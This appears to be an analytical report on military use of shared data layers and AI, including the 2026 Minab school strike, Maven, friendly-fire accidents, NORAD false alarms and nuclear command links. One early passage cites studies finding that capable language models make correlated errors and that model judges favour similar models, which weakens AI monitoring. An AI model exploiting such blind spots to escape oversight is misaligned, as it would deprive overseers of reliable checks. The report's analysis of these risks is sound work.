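Even if the model never goes offline, many offices that rely on it may make the same mistake. Suppose one office uses a model to decide whether a drone report describes a missile launcher, and a second office checks the result with a model of its own. If each is wrong with probability p, the chance that both are wrong is

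p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between the two offices' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always occur together. With p at 10%, both offices are wrong 1% of the time when ρ is 0, 5.5% when it is 0.5, and 10% when it is 1, in which case the second check adds nothing.

Two offices that use the same model won't always get the same answer, but their errors will overlap heavily. The database test by Ma and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much. The best agent averaged 57% success per try, and at least one of five tries was right on 70% of the questions. If every try at every question had had the same 57% chance of success, the second figure would have been about 98.5%. It was lower because some questions are harder than others, so repeated tries tend to fail on the same ones.

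Systems that use different models may still fail together. Decades ago, engineers tried a similar remedy by having separate teams write the same program, hoping they would make different mistakes. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. In a million test cases, two or more versions failed on the same case 1,255 times, far more often than if their errors had been unrelated. Some programmers had made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem, even though they worked separately.

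Language models show a similar pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, using two public leaderboards and a job-application screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more similar errors, but larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

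Goel, Struber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure of similarity that adjusts for each model's accuracy. They too found that models' mistakes grow more alike as the models become more capable. They also found that a model acting as a judge gives higher scores to models similar to itself. A military that uses one model to monitor another could therefore miss errors they share.

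Part of the overlap may come from the tests. If five reference answers in a hundred are wrong, two perfect models will both lose marks on those five, with identical "errors". The effect is greatest for accurate models because they make few real errors. Jin and colleagues found faulty answer keys, so this is a realistic possibility. The studies also used older models and mostly multiple-choice questions, which are very different from judging whether a blurred shape is a launcher. The 60% figure therefore doesn't transfer to Maven, though there is no good reason to assume that the correlation there is zero.

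A second model is still useful because disagreement between the two exposes every case in which only one is wrong. If the 60% figure did apply, disagreement would also expose 40% of the cases in which both are wrong. But the Pentagon's new mix of suppliers protects it better against losing a model than against shared misjudgements. To catch those, as with circular reporting, the second check should start from the original evidence or go to an analyst who hasn't yet seen either model's answer.

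### Whether one layer is easier to defend

Dozens of old systems are hard to protect because each has its own passwords and faults, and perhaps only one contractor who still understands the code. No one can watch all of them at once. With a common layer, engineers can fix a flaw for every unit at the same time, keep one log, and see when people in Hawaii and Colorado open the same file with the same password.

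Whether that outweighs the shared weakness depends on how much safer the single layer is. If 40 separate systems each have a 5% chance of a serious breach in a year, and one layer carrying all 40 also has a 5% chance, both arrangements lose an average of two systems a year. The separate systems will suffer at least one breach in 87% of years, but will almost never lose ten at once. The shared layer will be breached in only one year in 20 on average, but all 40 systems will be lost when it is.

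If better security cuts the layer's risk to 1%, the average loss falls from 2 systems a year to 0.4. Pooling is then better unless losing all 40 together is more than five times as bad as losing 40 at different times. That probably isn't true of payroll records, but it could be true of the systems that a headquarters fights with, because staff who lose one or two can work around the gap with the rest. The comparison somewhat overstates the disadvantage of a shared layer, since old systems often run the same operating system and can also fail together.

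The Army has some evidence that it can contain a fault. An officer of the 4th Infantry Division told Axios that during recent testing, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one NGC2 application and automatically quarantined it while staff investigated. In a collection of separate systems, the same behaviour might have gone unnoticed for months. However, this was one application in one test, and quarantine causes little disruption only when little else depends on the software. Isolating the tool that converts incoming data would cut off every application that uses the converted data.

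Central patching has a similar drawback, because it spreads a bad update as easily as a good one. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. The Army could limit the damage by updating one division first and waiting before it updates the next, but this would leave a known flaw open for longer in the second division.

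Some soldiers at the 2026 exercise kept whiteboard maps as a backup because they were still learning to use their tablets. Others temporarily lost parts of the platform when connections failed. A whiteboard is slow and soon out of date, but it shares no server, password or model with the tablet. It will become less useful as a backup if units stop practising with it once they trust the software.

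## What does the Minab school strike show about data passed between systems?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles destroyed a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, part of Iran's armed forces, and its building had once belonged to the base. American target data apparently still described the building as military, although an American analyst had recorded the change in 2019.

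Counts of the dead differ. Airwars, a London group that records civilian harm in wars, has identified 157 of the dead by name: 123 children, all 13 or younger, and 34 adults. It puts the total between 157 and 168, according to the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Iranian figures are higher. Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore reported for CNN, in *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, that state media gave a toll of at least 168 children and 14 teachers, while Stewart and Zengerle (2026) cite Iranian officials who said more than 175 people died. Airwars' count is probably the most reliable because it rests on names, though it may miss unidentified victims. Many reports say the school was for girls, but boys studied there too.

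### What the military has confirmed

People briefed on a preliminary military inquiry told The New York Times (2026) in March that it had concluded the United States was responsible. Public evidence supports this. A video shows a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the neighbouring base, and no other country in the war uses Tomahawks.

A general from outside US Central Command, which runs the war, then led a formal investigation and submitted a report in April. Cohen's *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* reported that Central Command was still holding the report in July and that about two dozen senators were demanding the findings. By then President Trump, who had first blamed Iran, had said that old intelligence or an American mistake was possible. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reported that, as of September, the US military had still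 not officially acknowledged responsibility.

Officials have said almost nothing on the record about the data. Admiral Brad Cooper, head of Central Command, said in May that the investigation was "complex" because the school lay on an active cruise missile base. The rest of the account comes from satellite images and from unnamed people who spoke to reporters, mainly at The New York Times and the Washington Post in March, CNN in July and Bloomberg in September. No published official finding supports any of the steps below.

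| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| By 2016 a fence and a separate entrance divide the school from the base | Visible in satellite images |
| The main target database still lists the building as military | Reported from unnamed sources |
| In 2019 an analyst records the change in a separate system | Reported from unnamed sources |
| Databases warn that information on Iranian targets needs updating | Reported from unnamed sources |
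| The school's own entry carries such a warning | Unknown |
| Senior commanders bypass the warnings | Reported from unnamed sources |
| Central Command produces coordinates from the old data | Reported from unnamed sources |
| Maven shows staff the age of the data and any warning | Unknown |
| An officer approves the target | Name and checks unknown |

### The entry for the building

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the main American database of possible targets, called MIDB. Each entry has its own number and one organisation responsible for keeping it current. For the Minab building, that was probably the DIA or Central Command's intelligence staff, according to a person quoted in the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* (2026). MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years late, according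 to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation.

Nobody has published the entry, and descriptions of it differ. People briefed on the inquiry told The New York Times that the DIA coding that Central Command received labelled the school a military target. One Washington Post source said the entry called the building a factory. Another knew only of an arms depot in the same area.

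The age of the entry is also uncertain. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound, but by 2016 a fence separated them. A description of the building as part of the base was therefore probably about ten years old, even if someone had opened or saved the entry since.

The analyst's 2019 note that the building had changed could have corrected the entry in the target database, but the analyst recorded it in a digital tool that had no link to that database. Others reviewed the site several times afterwards, but none of them updated the entry. A US official told the Associated Press that the staff who develop targets did not know the building was a school.

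A no-strike list is supposed to catch such cases. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, said it was well known there that the list was out of date, and that work to update it stopped when Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, cut the center's staff.

Old satellite images only partly explain the strike on the school. The Decoder cites The New York Times as reporting that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. But a picture from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, according to *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a summary of American reporting by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV. An analyst who checked a clear image from 2019 to see whether the building was still military would have had good reason to doubt it. So either nobody checked, or the image used was too poor to help.

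### The warnings

Both databases, MIDB and MARS, also contained warnings that staff had to update information about Iranian targets before using it, according to an account of CNN's July report by China's state news agency, *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (袁, 2026). Senior commanders went ahead without the updates, and two of CNN's sources said they did so for "expediency".

The warnings seem to have reached people with the power to act on them. According to Common Dreams, an American news site, CNN's sources said that senior officials received messages about the intelligence behind the target list. But these accounts concern many targets in Iran, and don't establish that the school's entry carried a warning or that whoever approved the school as a target saw one.

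A warning that covers many entries is easy to dismiss. Suppose 500 of 1,000 targets carry the same notice and five of those 500 are wrong. A commander who ignores the notice on any one target has a 99% chance of being right, but if the commander ignores it on all 500, the force will attack five wrong places. A notice that also gave a reason, such as "an analyst reported new entrances and a playground in 2019", would have been much harder to ignore, but that information was in the other system.

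### Maven's part

Central Command was using Maven to plan strikes, and the Washington Post reports that Maven suggested targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The New York Times reports that Central Command officers produced the school's coordinates from the DIA's data. Both reports can be true if the officers worked in Maven, but nobody has published a record of how this target moved through the system.

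Bloomberg reported in September that some Central Command staff had mistakenly expected Maven to flag outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself, according to a summary in the Ukrainian magazine Focus (Калинин, 2026, *Провал разведки и технологий*). Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

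That answer obviously serves Palantir's interests, but it is a reasonable account of who owns the data. It doesn't settle whether Maven should have raised an alarm. Engineers could have used the action conditions in Palantir's general platform to write a rule that stopped any target last reviewed more than two years earlier. It is unclear whether Maven had such a rule, whether someone could override it, or whether Maven received the review date. If staff wrongly believed this safeguard existed, they had less reason to check for themselves.

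### Was a language model involved?

There is no public evidence that a language model selected, described or checked the school. The question arose because Anthropic's Claude was available in Maven at the time. Investigators examined whether AI models or other software were to blame, and officials told The New York Times in March that new technology was an unlikely cause. The newspaper also reported that Claude did not directly create targets, but helped to identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

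Other reports give Claude a larger part in the campaign. The Decoder, citing earlier coverage, writes that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. Even if that figure is right, it doesn't show that Claude suggested the school. The United States had been preparing target lists for Iran for decades, and a former senior defence official told the Washington Post that it would be surprising if the building wasn't already on one.

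The Arms Control Association's article *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that, according to a preliminary Central Command assessment, the site had been added to an AI-generated list without adequate supervision. The other accounts of the preliminary findings do not include this claim, and the article also calls AI's role unclear.

The September reports named over-reliance on AI among the causes. According to CCTV's account of them, this meant staff relied too much on Maven, which is mostly conventional software. Trusting a platform to notice old data is a different mistake from letting a language model choose a target. Nobody outside the government has seen the logs, so Claude could still have played a minor role, such as summarising a file on the site.

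### An old human error?

Militaries were bombing the wrong buildings because of old data long before they had Maven. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, the CIA used outdated maps and mistook the Chinese embassy in Belgrade for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. The strike killed three people. George Tenet, then the CIA's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his staff had too much work.

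In Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, former officials and people familiar with the bombing give a similar account of Minab. They say human analysts missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, or failed to enter what they found in the targeting database.

This explains how the entry became wrong better than it explains why the entry stayed wrong. In the Belgrade case, the planners received a false identification and assumed that someone had checked it. In the Minab case, an analyst had found the error seven years before the strike, and the databases had marked the information on Iranian targets as old. The claim that any system would have passed the error on is therefore too strong. A system that attached the analyst's note to the target entry would have given later reviewers something to act on.

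### A failure of integration?

Central Command received the target and its false label from the DIA, but the correction that would have given it a reason to drop the target stayed in the tool where the analyst had written it. According to the Los Angeles Times, at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to the official target database, so other corrections may not be reaching it either.

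Linking the systems would not have been enough to remove the school from the target list. The software would have received an entry from the responsible agency listing the site as military and an analyst's note suggesting otherwise. If its rule was to use the official source when records conflicted, the school would have stayed on the list. A safer rule would suspend any target with conflicting records until a person had looked at a recent image, though that would also delay some valid strikes.

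The bypassed warnings fit this explanation less well. If commanders received both the data and the warnings and went ahead anyway, connecting more systems would not have changed the decision. If the warnings instead reached senior commanders while officers further along saw only a target and its coordinates in Maven, the warnings would have been lost in a conventional link, with no language model involved. None of the reports describes what those officers saw.

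### A failure of pace?

CNN's sources said that senior Pentagon officials pressed junior officers for targets just before the war and for weeks after it began. Staff updated the most urgent ones first, such as missile launchers and aircraft, which were mobile and directly threatened American forces. Lower-priority fixed sites had to wait, and the information on many was still out of date when the war started. The Washington Post reported that planners also added hundreds of locations to the list in the last weeks, but it is unclear whether the school was one of them.

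Central Command also had fewer people to catch mistakes. Zhang (2026), in *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI*, reports that its civilian-harm team had shrunk from ten people to one. Калинин writes that Bloomberg found nobody from the team had checked the Minab site before the strike.

But a school is a fixed site, and staff had seven years to correct the entry. The strike also came on the first day of the war, when the side that starts it has the most control over timing. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip target vetting, an optional check on the accuracy of the intelligence, in the opening strikes of a new campaign. It is unclear whether Central Command vetted the target. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led Project Maven, said a command had no excuse for failing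 to verify its intelligence.

How quickly targets can be checked depends heavily on the number of analysts. If comparing one target with a recent image takes half an hour, 1,000 targets take 500 hours, which is one ten-hour day for fifty analysts or 50 days for one. Proper vetting takes longer, but this comparison might have been enough for Minab, because an image from December 2025 showed dozens of people in the courtyard, apparently playing.

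Faster software can worsen the shortage of people who verify targets. If Maven lets planners prepare targets much faster and the number of verifiers stays the same or falls, unverified targets accumulate. Commanders must then delay strikes, hire more verifiers or accept more risk, and according to CNN they accepted more risk.

### What evidence would decide

The explanations can all be partly true. An old mistake could have produced the label, a missing link between databases could have preserved it, and staff in a hurry could have skipped the last check. The bypassed warnings look like the most important failure on present evidence, because following them would have led staff to look at recent information about the site, whether or not the databases were linked. This judgement depends on unnamed sources, and several kinds of record could overturn it.

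| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Old human error | Wrong entries were equally common in earlier campaigns planned without Maven | Staff usually corrected such entries when a note was in the same database |
| Failure of integration | Logs show that the approving officer saw no date, note or warning | Logs show a clear warning on that officer's screen |
| Failure of pace | Reviewers had only minutes for this target, and targets with longer reviews were wrong less often | Reviewers had ample time for this target and approved it anyway |

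Central Command holds much of this evidence. Investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, but Cohen reports that the command let only a handful of officers see the interviews. Commanders who were still attacking Iran could have used lessons from them. The DIA almost always reviews all the relevant intelligence after a notable strike, but it had not begun that separate review by early July. One US official said the independent investigation was meant to replace it. Another CNN source disagreed and said both could have gone ahead at once.

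The Yeshiva World reports that Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and made more use of AI to verify intelligence. Some targeting experts want software to compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. Such a check could have caught the error at Minab, since the school's play area appears on Google Earth from 2017. It would need the right sources, a rule for handling conflicting data and someone with the authority to put a target on hold. Staff would also need to know which checks the software performs, and some apparently did not know this about Maven.

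## Did keeping systems apart prevent accidents or cause them?

Little information about Minab is public, but investigators have reported in detail on several older accidents. In some, people died because one part of a force lacked information that another part had. In others, a link carried a false warning or a wrong position to people who had to act on it quickly.

### Two helicopters over northern Iraq

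On 14 April 1994 two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. The United States and its allies had closed the area to Iraqi aircraft, and the fighters had come to check that it was clear. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) reports that the crew of an AWACS, a radar aircraft that directs other aircraft, knew the helicopters were in the area, but the F-15 pilots did not.

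The daily flight order should have shown the F-15 pilots when the helicopters would be flying. It gave times for other aircraft, but listed the helicopters only "as required" because their schedule kept changing. According to Leveson, Allen and Storey's *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, the Army sent out daily updates, but they arrived too late for the next day's order, and nobody had set up a way to get them to the Air Force's planners. The head of an F-16 squadron had made a special effort to get the helicopter schedules because his pilots sometimes flew low. The F-15 squadron never flew low missions and had not asked for the schedules. The commander of the whole operation flew with the F-16s, saw the schedules at their briefings, and assumed that every squadron had them.

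The pilots couldn't talk to each other either. The helicopters were on a different radio frequency, and the F-15s used an anti-jamming mode that the Black Hawks' radios lacked. The F-15 pilots could switch that mode off, and their orders required them to do so when talking to several other types of aircraft, but the orders didn't list Black Hawks. Six months earlier, helicopter pilots had complained that fighters kept locking radar onto them, and had asked for a way to reach the fighters by radio.

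The F-15s also queried the helicopters electronically. In one mode, the helicopters were using the wrong code. In another, the lead pilot's display showed a friendly response for about a second, then nothing for four or five seconds. The accident board's president blamed the helicopters' incorrect code. But GAO found that the fighters should have received a response to some of their queries whatever code the helicopters used, and nobody has fully explained why they didn't.

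One data link that did work may have made matters worse. When the helicopters flew among mountains, their radar returns faded, and the AWACS crew dropped the helicopter symbol from the display. An officer later testified that the link was sending the same picture to commanders on the ground, and that the crew didn't want to send them an inaccurate position. When the F-15 pilots reported unknown aircraft, the crew had no symbol to remind them of the Black Hawks. The symbol came back only just before the attack.

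The two remaining safeguards failed. Each F-15 pilot flew past once to identify the helicopters, but too fast and too far away to see their markings, and the lead pilot mistook them for Iraqi ones. An officer on the AWACS had the authority to stop the attack and heard the pilots report what they had seen, but he testified that he had no idea they would fire so soon. Afterwards, commanders put helicopter flight times in the daily order and gave the Black Hawks radios that could reach the fighters.

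### A Patriot battery on its own

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down two friendly jets. On 23 March, one battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's software had classified the jet as a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire.

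A British board of inquiry, whose findings the Ministry of Defence published in 2004, concluded that the battery was working largely alone. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its battalion headquarters only through a nearby battery. The board thought the crew would have been more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly if they had had a fuller picture of the airspace. A better link would not have fixed the Tornado's identification equipment, which had probably failed. The battery also had not loaded one of the sets of codes it could have used to check the aircraft.

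On 2 April 2003 a Patriot unit mistook a US Navy F/A-18 for a ballistic missile and killed its pilot. A 2005 report on Patriot's performance by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that people tended to assume air defence systems routinely shared and matched their data, but the necessary links and software did not exist.

### Friendly fire in the Red Sea and over Kuwait

The cruiser USS Gettysburg was far better connected than the Patriot battery, but some of its connections were failing. On 22 December 2024 it shot down a US Navy F/A-18F over the Red Sea and nearly hit another. The jet had been on a refuelling mission, according to The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*, and its crew ejected safely. The Navy published its findings on 4 December 2025, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings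 of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025).

Investigators recorded "numerous losses" of the Link 16 radio network leading up to USS Gettysburg's shootdown of a friendly F/A-18. Identification signals from friendly aircraft were out of date, were missing from displays, or did not match tracks from Cooperative Engagement Capability, the Navy's radar-sharing network. Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* adds that the sailors on watch did not clearly understand which identification functions were working.

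A link that keeps dropping out can be more confusing than no link at all. The Patriot crew had reason to know how little they could see, but a crew with an unreliable link may not know when it has failed. If a fault they don't know about removes a friendly symbol from the screen, they will consider only the possibility that the aircraft is hostile.

The Navy blamed the shootdown more on people's decisions and training than on technical failure. According to the Washington Examiner's *Avoidable mishaps during USS Harry S Truman deployment could have been 'catastrophic'*, the investigation called the commanding officer's decision to fire "neither reasonable nor prudent" and found that action at several levels could have prevented it. The Navy also blamed too little joint training with the rest of the carrier group and a lack of forceful challenge from others on the cruiser. The crew was also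 under strain. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* notes that the group had entered the Red Sea only seven days earlier, and that Houthi forces in Yemen had just answered its first attack with drones and missiles sooner than the crew expected.

Much less is known about the loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait on 2 March 2026, local time, during the war with Iran. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributes the loss to Kuwaiti air defences and confirms that all six crew members survived. AVweb's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* cites press reports suggesting that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles while responding to Iranian drones, though CENTCOM had not confirmed this. None of these accounts describes what data the Kuwaiti pilot had or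 which links were working, and no published finding supports counting the case as a failure of allied data-sharing.

### False alarms at NORAD

NORAD is the joint American and Canadian command that warns of air and missile attack. On 9 November 1979 its screens showed a mass Soviet missile attack because a scenario from a computer test had got into the live warning display. The system automatically sent the false warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain.

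Newspapers reported that somebody had loaded the wrong tape. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) calls this a distortion, because software under test had entered the live display and nobody could explain how. Hartinger (1980), who commanded NORAD, told the Air Force chief of staff that months of tests had failed to reproduce the exact fault, and that the cause could have been human error, computer error or both.

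Officers caught the mistake because satellites and some radars sent their data directly to the other command centres as well as to NORAD. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, had noticed signs that the attack wasn't real. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way, but the radars had detected none. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, wrote in a memo to President Carter that officers ruled out an attack in under six minutes (in Odom, Brzezinski and Brown's *NORAD False Alarm*, 1979). The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes.

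The warning still caused ten fighters to take off, along with the aircraft from which the president would command American forces in a nuclear war, though the president was not aboard. No nuclear-armed aircraft moved.

NORAD's remedy was to separate the systems. It banned connecting the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned, and it built a $16 million test centre at another site, according to GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981).

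Seven months later, a faulty 46-cent chip caused another false alarm. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a message to check that the lines were working. US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) explain in their report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* that this message had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos at random. Early on 3 June, Strategic Air Command's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles, and 18 seconds later they showed 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. NORAD had no sign of a launch and could not see what it was sending out.

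The command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false, because the direct feeds from the sensors showed nothing, the numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were receiving different numbers. Even so, the alert took 33 minutes to end, according to the timeline in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), while an intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive. A flying command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, because its crew was still following steps the alert had triggered.

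The fault returned on 6 June while NORAD was trying to reproduce it, and the bomber crews started their engines again. A software change meant to catch the error did not do so immediately, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980). NORAD then removed the missile counts from the line-check message and added a screen showing its outgoing warnings. Until then, Strategic Air Command's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. Under new orders, the officer had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feeds first, under most conditions.

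Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who treats these alarms as "normal accidents" in Perrow's sense, objects to the focus on the chip. He thinks officials blamed a cheap part or a careless person to avoid admitting that the warning system had deeper design faults. The line-check message supports his view, because engineers had added it to make the system more dependable, but it also let a broken chip trigger false reports of an attack.

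### A battery change in Afghanistan

In the NORAD cases, people had a second source to check against, but an American air controller north of Kandahar, Afghanistan, did not use one on 5 December 2001. The Washington Post reported in March 2002 that he had worked out a Taliban target's position with a GPS receiver before its battery died. After he changed the battery, the receiver showed its own position, as it was designed to do. He did not realise this and passed those coordinates to a B-52 bomber.

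A satellite-guided bomb of about 900 kg then struck the friendly position, killing three American soldiers and at least five of their Afghan allies. Hamid Karzai, who would soon lead Afghanistan, was nearby and was slightly injured.

Every part of the link worked. The coordinates were in a valid format, the radio carried them correctly and the bomb went to the position they gave, but no step compared that position with the controller's own. With an older unguided bomb, the crew would have had to find the target some other way, such as by sight or radar, which might have exposed the mistake or caused a different one.

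### What a data layer or a language model would have changed

The investigations are detailed enough to support some rough answers about how a modern system would have handled these old accidents, but the answers are speculative because the system would have changed other things too. Kuwait is missing from the table because too little information is public.

| Accident | Shared data layer | Language model |
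|---|---|---|
| Black Hawks, 1994 | Would have helped with schedules, less with positions once mountains hid the helicopters | Could have found the schedules before take-off |
| Tornado, 2003 | Would probably have helped, if the battery had had the equipment to receive it | Little use in a one-minute decision |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Would have helped only over a more reliable connection | Could have collected reports of faults beforehand |
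| NORAD, 1979 | Could have spread the test data further | Not needed, since fixed software can compare sensors |
| NORAD, 1980 | Could have hidden the disagreement between posts | Not needed, for the same reason |
| Afghanistan, 2001 | Would have helped if it held the controller's position and checked it | Not needed, since a simple distance check would do |

The Black Hawk case is the strongest argument for a shared layer. One squadron had the helicopters' schedules, and a shared layer could have let all the others read the same entry. It could also have kept the helicopters' last known position on the map, labelled with its age. But the AWACS crew had to decide whether to keep the symbol using the tools they had, and they removed it to avoid misleading anyone. A shared layer would help only if its designers gave people a way to show that they were unsure.

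In 1980 the command posts benefited from having separate displays. If the displays had all taken the number of missiles from one shared record, they would all have shown 200, and the disagreement between them, one of the three clues to the error, would have disappeared. The direct sensor feeds would still have revealed the error, provided nobody had replaced them with the shared record to save money.

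A language model could have helped most before the Black Hawks reached the mountains. When their pilots left a town near the border, they told the AWACS that they were heading for "Lima". The controller didn't know that this was the code name for Irbil, a city deep inside the zone, and didn't look it up, so he continued to believe that the helicopters were near the edge. A model that added the meaning of code names to radio messages could have corrected his mistake in seconds, as could an ordinary lookup table. The task is simple enough for a current model to do well.

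A model could also have made some of these errors harder to spot. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* asks readers to imagine the officers seeing an assessment from a sophisticated AI system instead of a row of numbers. A telephone call to NORAD might not have settled the matter if NORAD's own staff did not know how the system had reached its conclusion. The random twos looked strange, which made the error easier to spot. A language model asked to summarise them might have written a plausible paragraph about a large attack and left out that the count had jumped from 2 to 200 in 18 seconds.

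### Why these cases give no accident rate

The number of deaths is a poor measure of how dangerous the links were, because the NORAD alarms killed nobody but could have contributed to a nuclear war. Separation looks worse by that measure, since the 1994 and 2003 shootdowns killed 29 people, compared with at least eight killed by the bomb in Afghanistan.

The number of known cases like these also doesn't show how common they are, because investigators write long reports when friendly forces kill each other or bombers start their engines, but rarely when a clerk corrects a wrong grid reference.

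In 1979 and the first half of 1980, NORAD staff logged 3,703 routine conferences about sensor data and 147 about possible threats. Four went on to the next level of alert, two because of real objects, such as a falling rocket body, and two because of faults inside the system. But before June 1980 NORAD kept no record of false data from its own computers and communications equipment. Its spokesmen guessed that such errors occurred two or three times a year. Without a count, nobody can work out what share of them led to an alert.

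A long period without accidents is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Before the Black Hawks were shot down, the operation had flown more than 50,000 hours over more than 1,000 days without a major accident. If major accidents had happened at random, on average once every 333 days, the chance of 1,000 days without one would still have been about 5% (e^−3). A commander could not have used that record to rule out a rate of roughly one accident a year.

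The accidents that separation prevented are even harder to count. Suppose gaps between systems stopped 40 wrong positions from reaching a weapon, and each would have had a 5% chance of causing a deadly strike. Separation would have prevented two strikes on average, and no investigator would have heard of either. Shared data must also have prevented some shootdowns without leaving a record, for instance when an F-16 pilot held fire because the schedule showed a helicopter nearby.

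Sorting the cases into two groups also takes judgement. An official who worked on the Black Hawk investigations counted more than 130 mistakes. Someone interested in data systems will notice the missing schedule, but GAO also found discipline problems among the F-15 pilots. In the same accident, a working data link gave the AWACS crew a reason to remove the symbol. The Minab strike is just as hard to classify, because a wrong entry passed between systems but its correction did not.

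The cases can show that a mechanism is real, such as a test scenario that can reach a live display. Engineers can look for the same mechanism in a new system without knowing how often it has caused an accident.

### Should nuclear command stay apart?

Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the people who decide whether the country is under attack separate from those who respond to it. They reasoned that both jobs would be done under extreme pressure and would require different judgements. They found nobody who disagreed, but almost no formal study of the question, and asked the Pentagon to study it.

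The modern debate is about data as well as people. The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for JADC2, now called CJADC2, has five lines of effort, one of which is to integrate nuclear command and control with JADC2. John Hyten, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, had said in 2020 that the two were intertwined.

Supporters of integration can point out that complete separation ended long ago. The satellites that warn of a nuclear attack also detect conventional missile launches, and some communications satellites serve both nuclear and conventional forces. In a war with a nuclear-armed enemy, a commander planning conventional strikes would need to know if one of them might look like the start of a nuclear attack. If nuclear and conventional staffs work from different information, they might not notice the risk in time.

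Sharing equipment also has risks. In *Escalation through Entanglement* (2018), James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment argued that if an enemy attacked shared American satellites or radars to weaken conventional operations, Washington could mistake the attack for an attempt to disable its nuclear command. Connecting more systems through CJADC2 could create more such targets and give intruders and false data more ways in.

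False data matter more when leaders have little time. According to Bruce Blair, a specialist in nuclear command cited by the National Security Archive, American planning in the late 1970s weakened an important safeguard by putting more emphasis than before on the option to launch missiles while under attack, and less on confirming the attack first. A false alarm in one country can also reach the other side's warning system without any data link. After the 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that such errors carried "tremendous danger". When reporters asked in 1980 whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one and start a chain of alerts, a defence official would not rule it out.

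The risk depends largely on the direction and degree of each link. A one-way feed could give conventional commanders missile warnings while physically preventing any data from flowing back into the nuclear system. An error in Maven then couldn't reach the nuclear warning display, though a false nuclear warning could still reach everyone on CJADC2, as the 1979 warning reached the fighter crews. A link that let conventional systems send data to the nuclear ones would be much harder to justify, because the people reading the warning would have only minutes to find a mistake.

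The integration policy was still in place in July 2025, when the Inspector General evaluated another of the strategy's five lines of effort. The strategy's public summary gives few details about which nuclear systems would connect or which way data would flow, so outsiders can't tell how much separation the Pentagon plans to keep.

Congress has been more specific about AI. In December 2024 it adopted a national policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the checks that prove an order is genuine and the requirement that people take deliberate action to carry out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The policy does not specify which data may go into the warning a president would see before deciding.

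## How can unplanned interactions be found before they cause harm?

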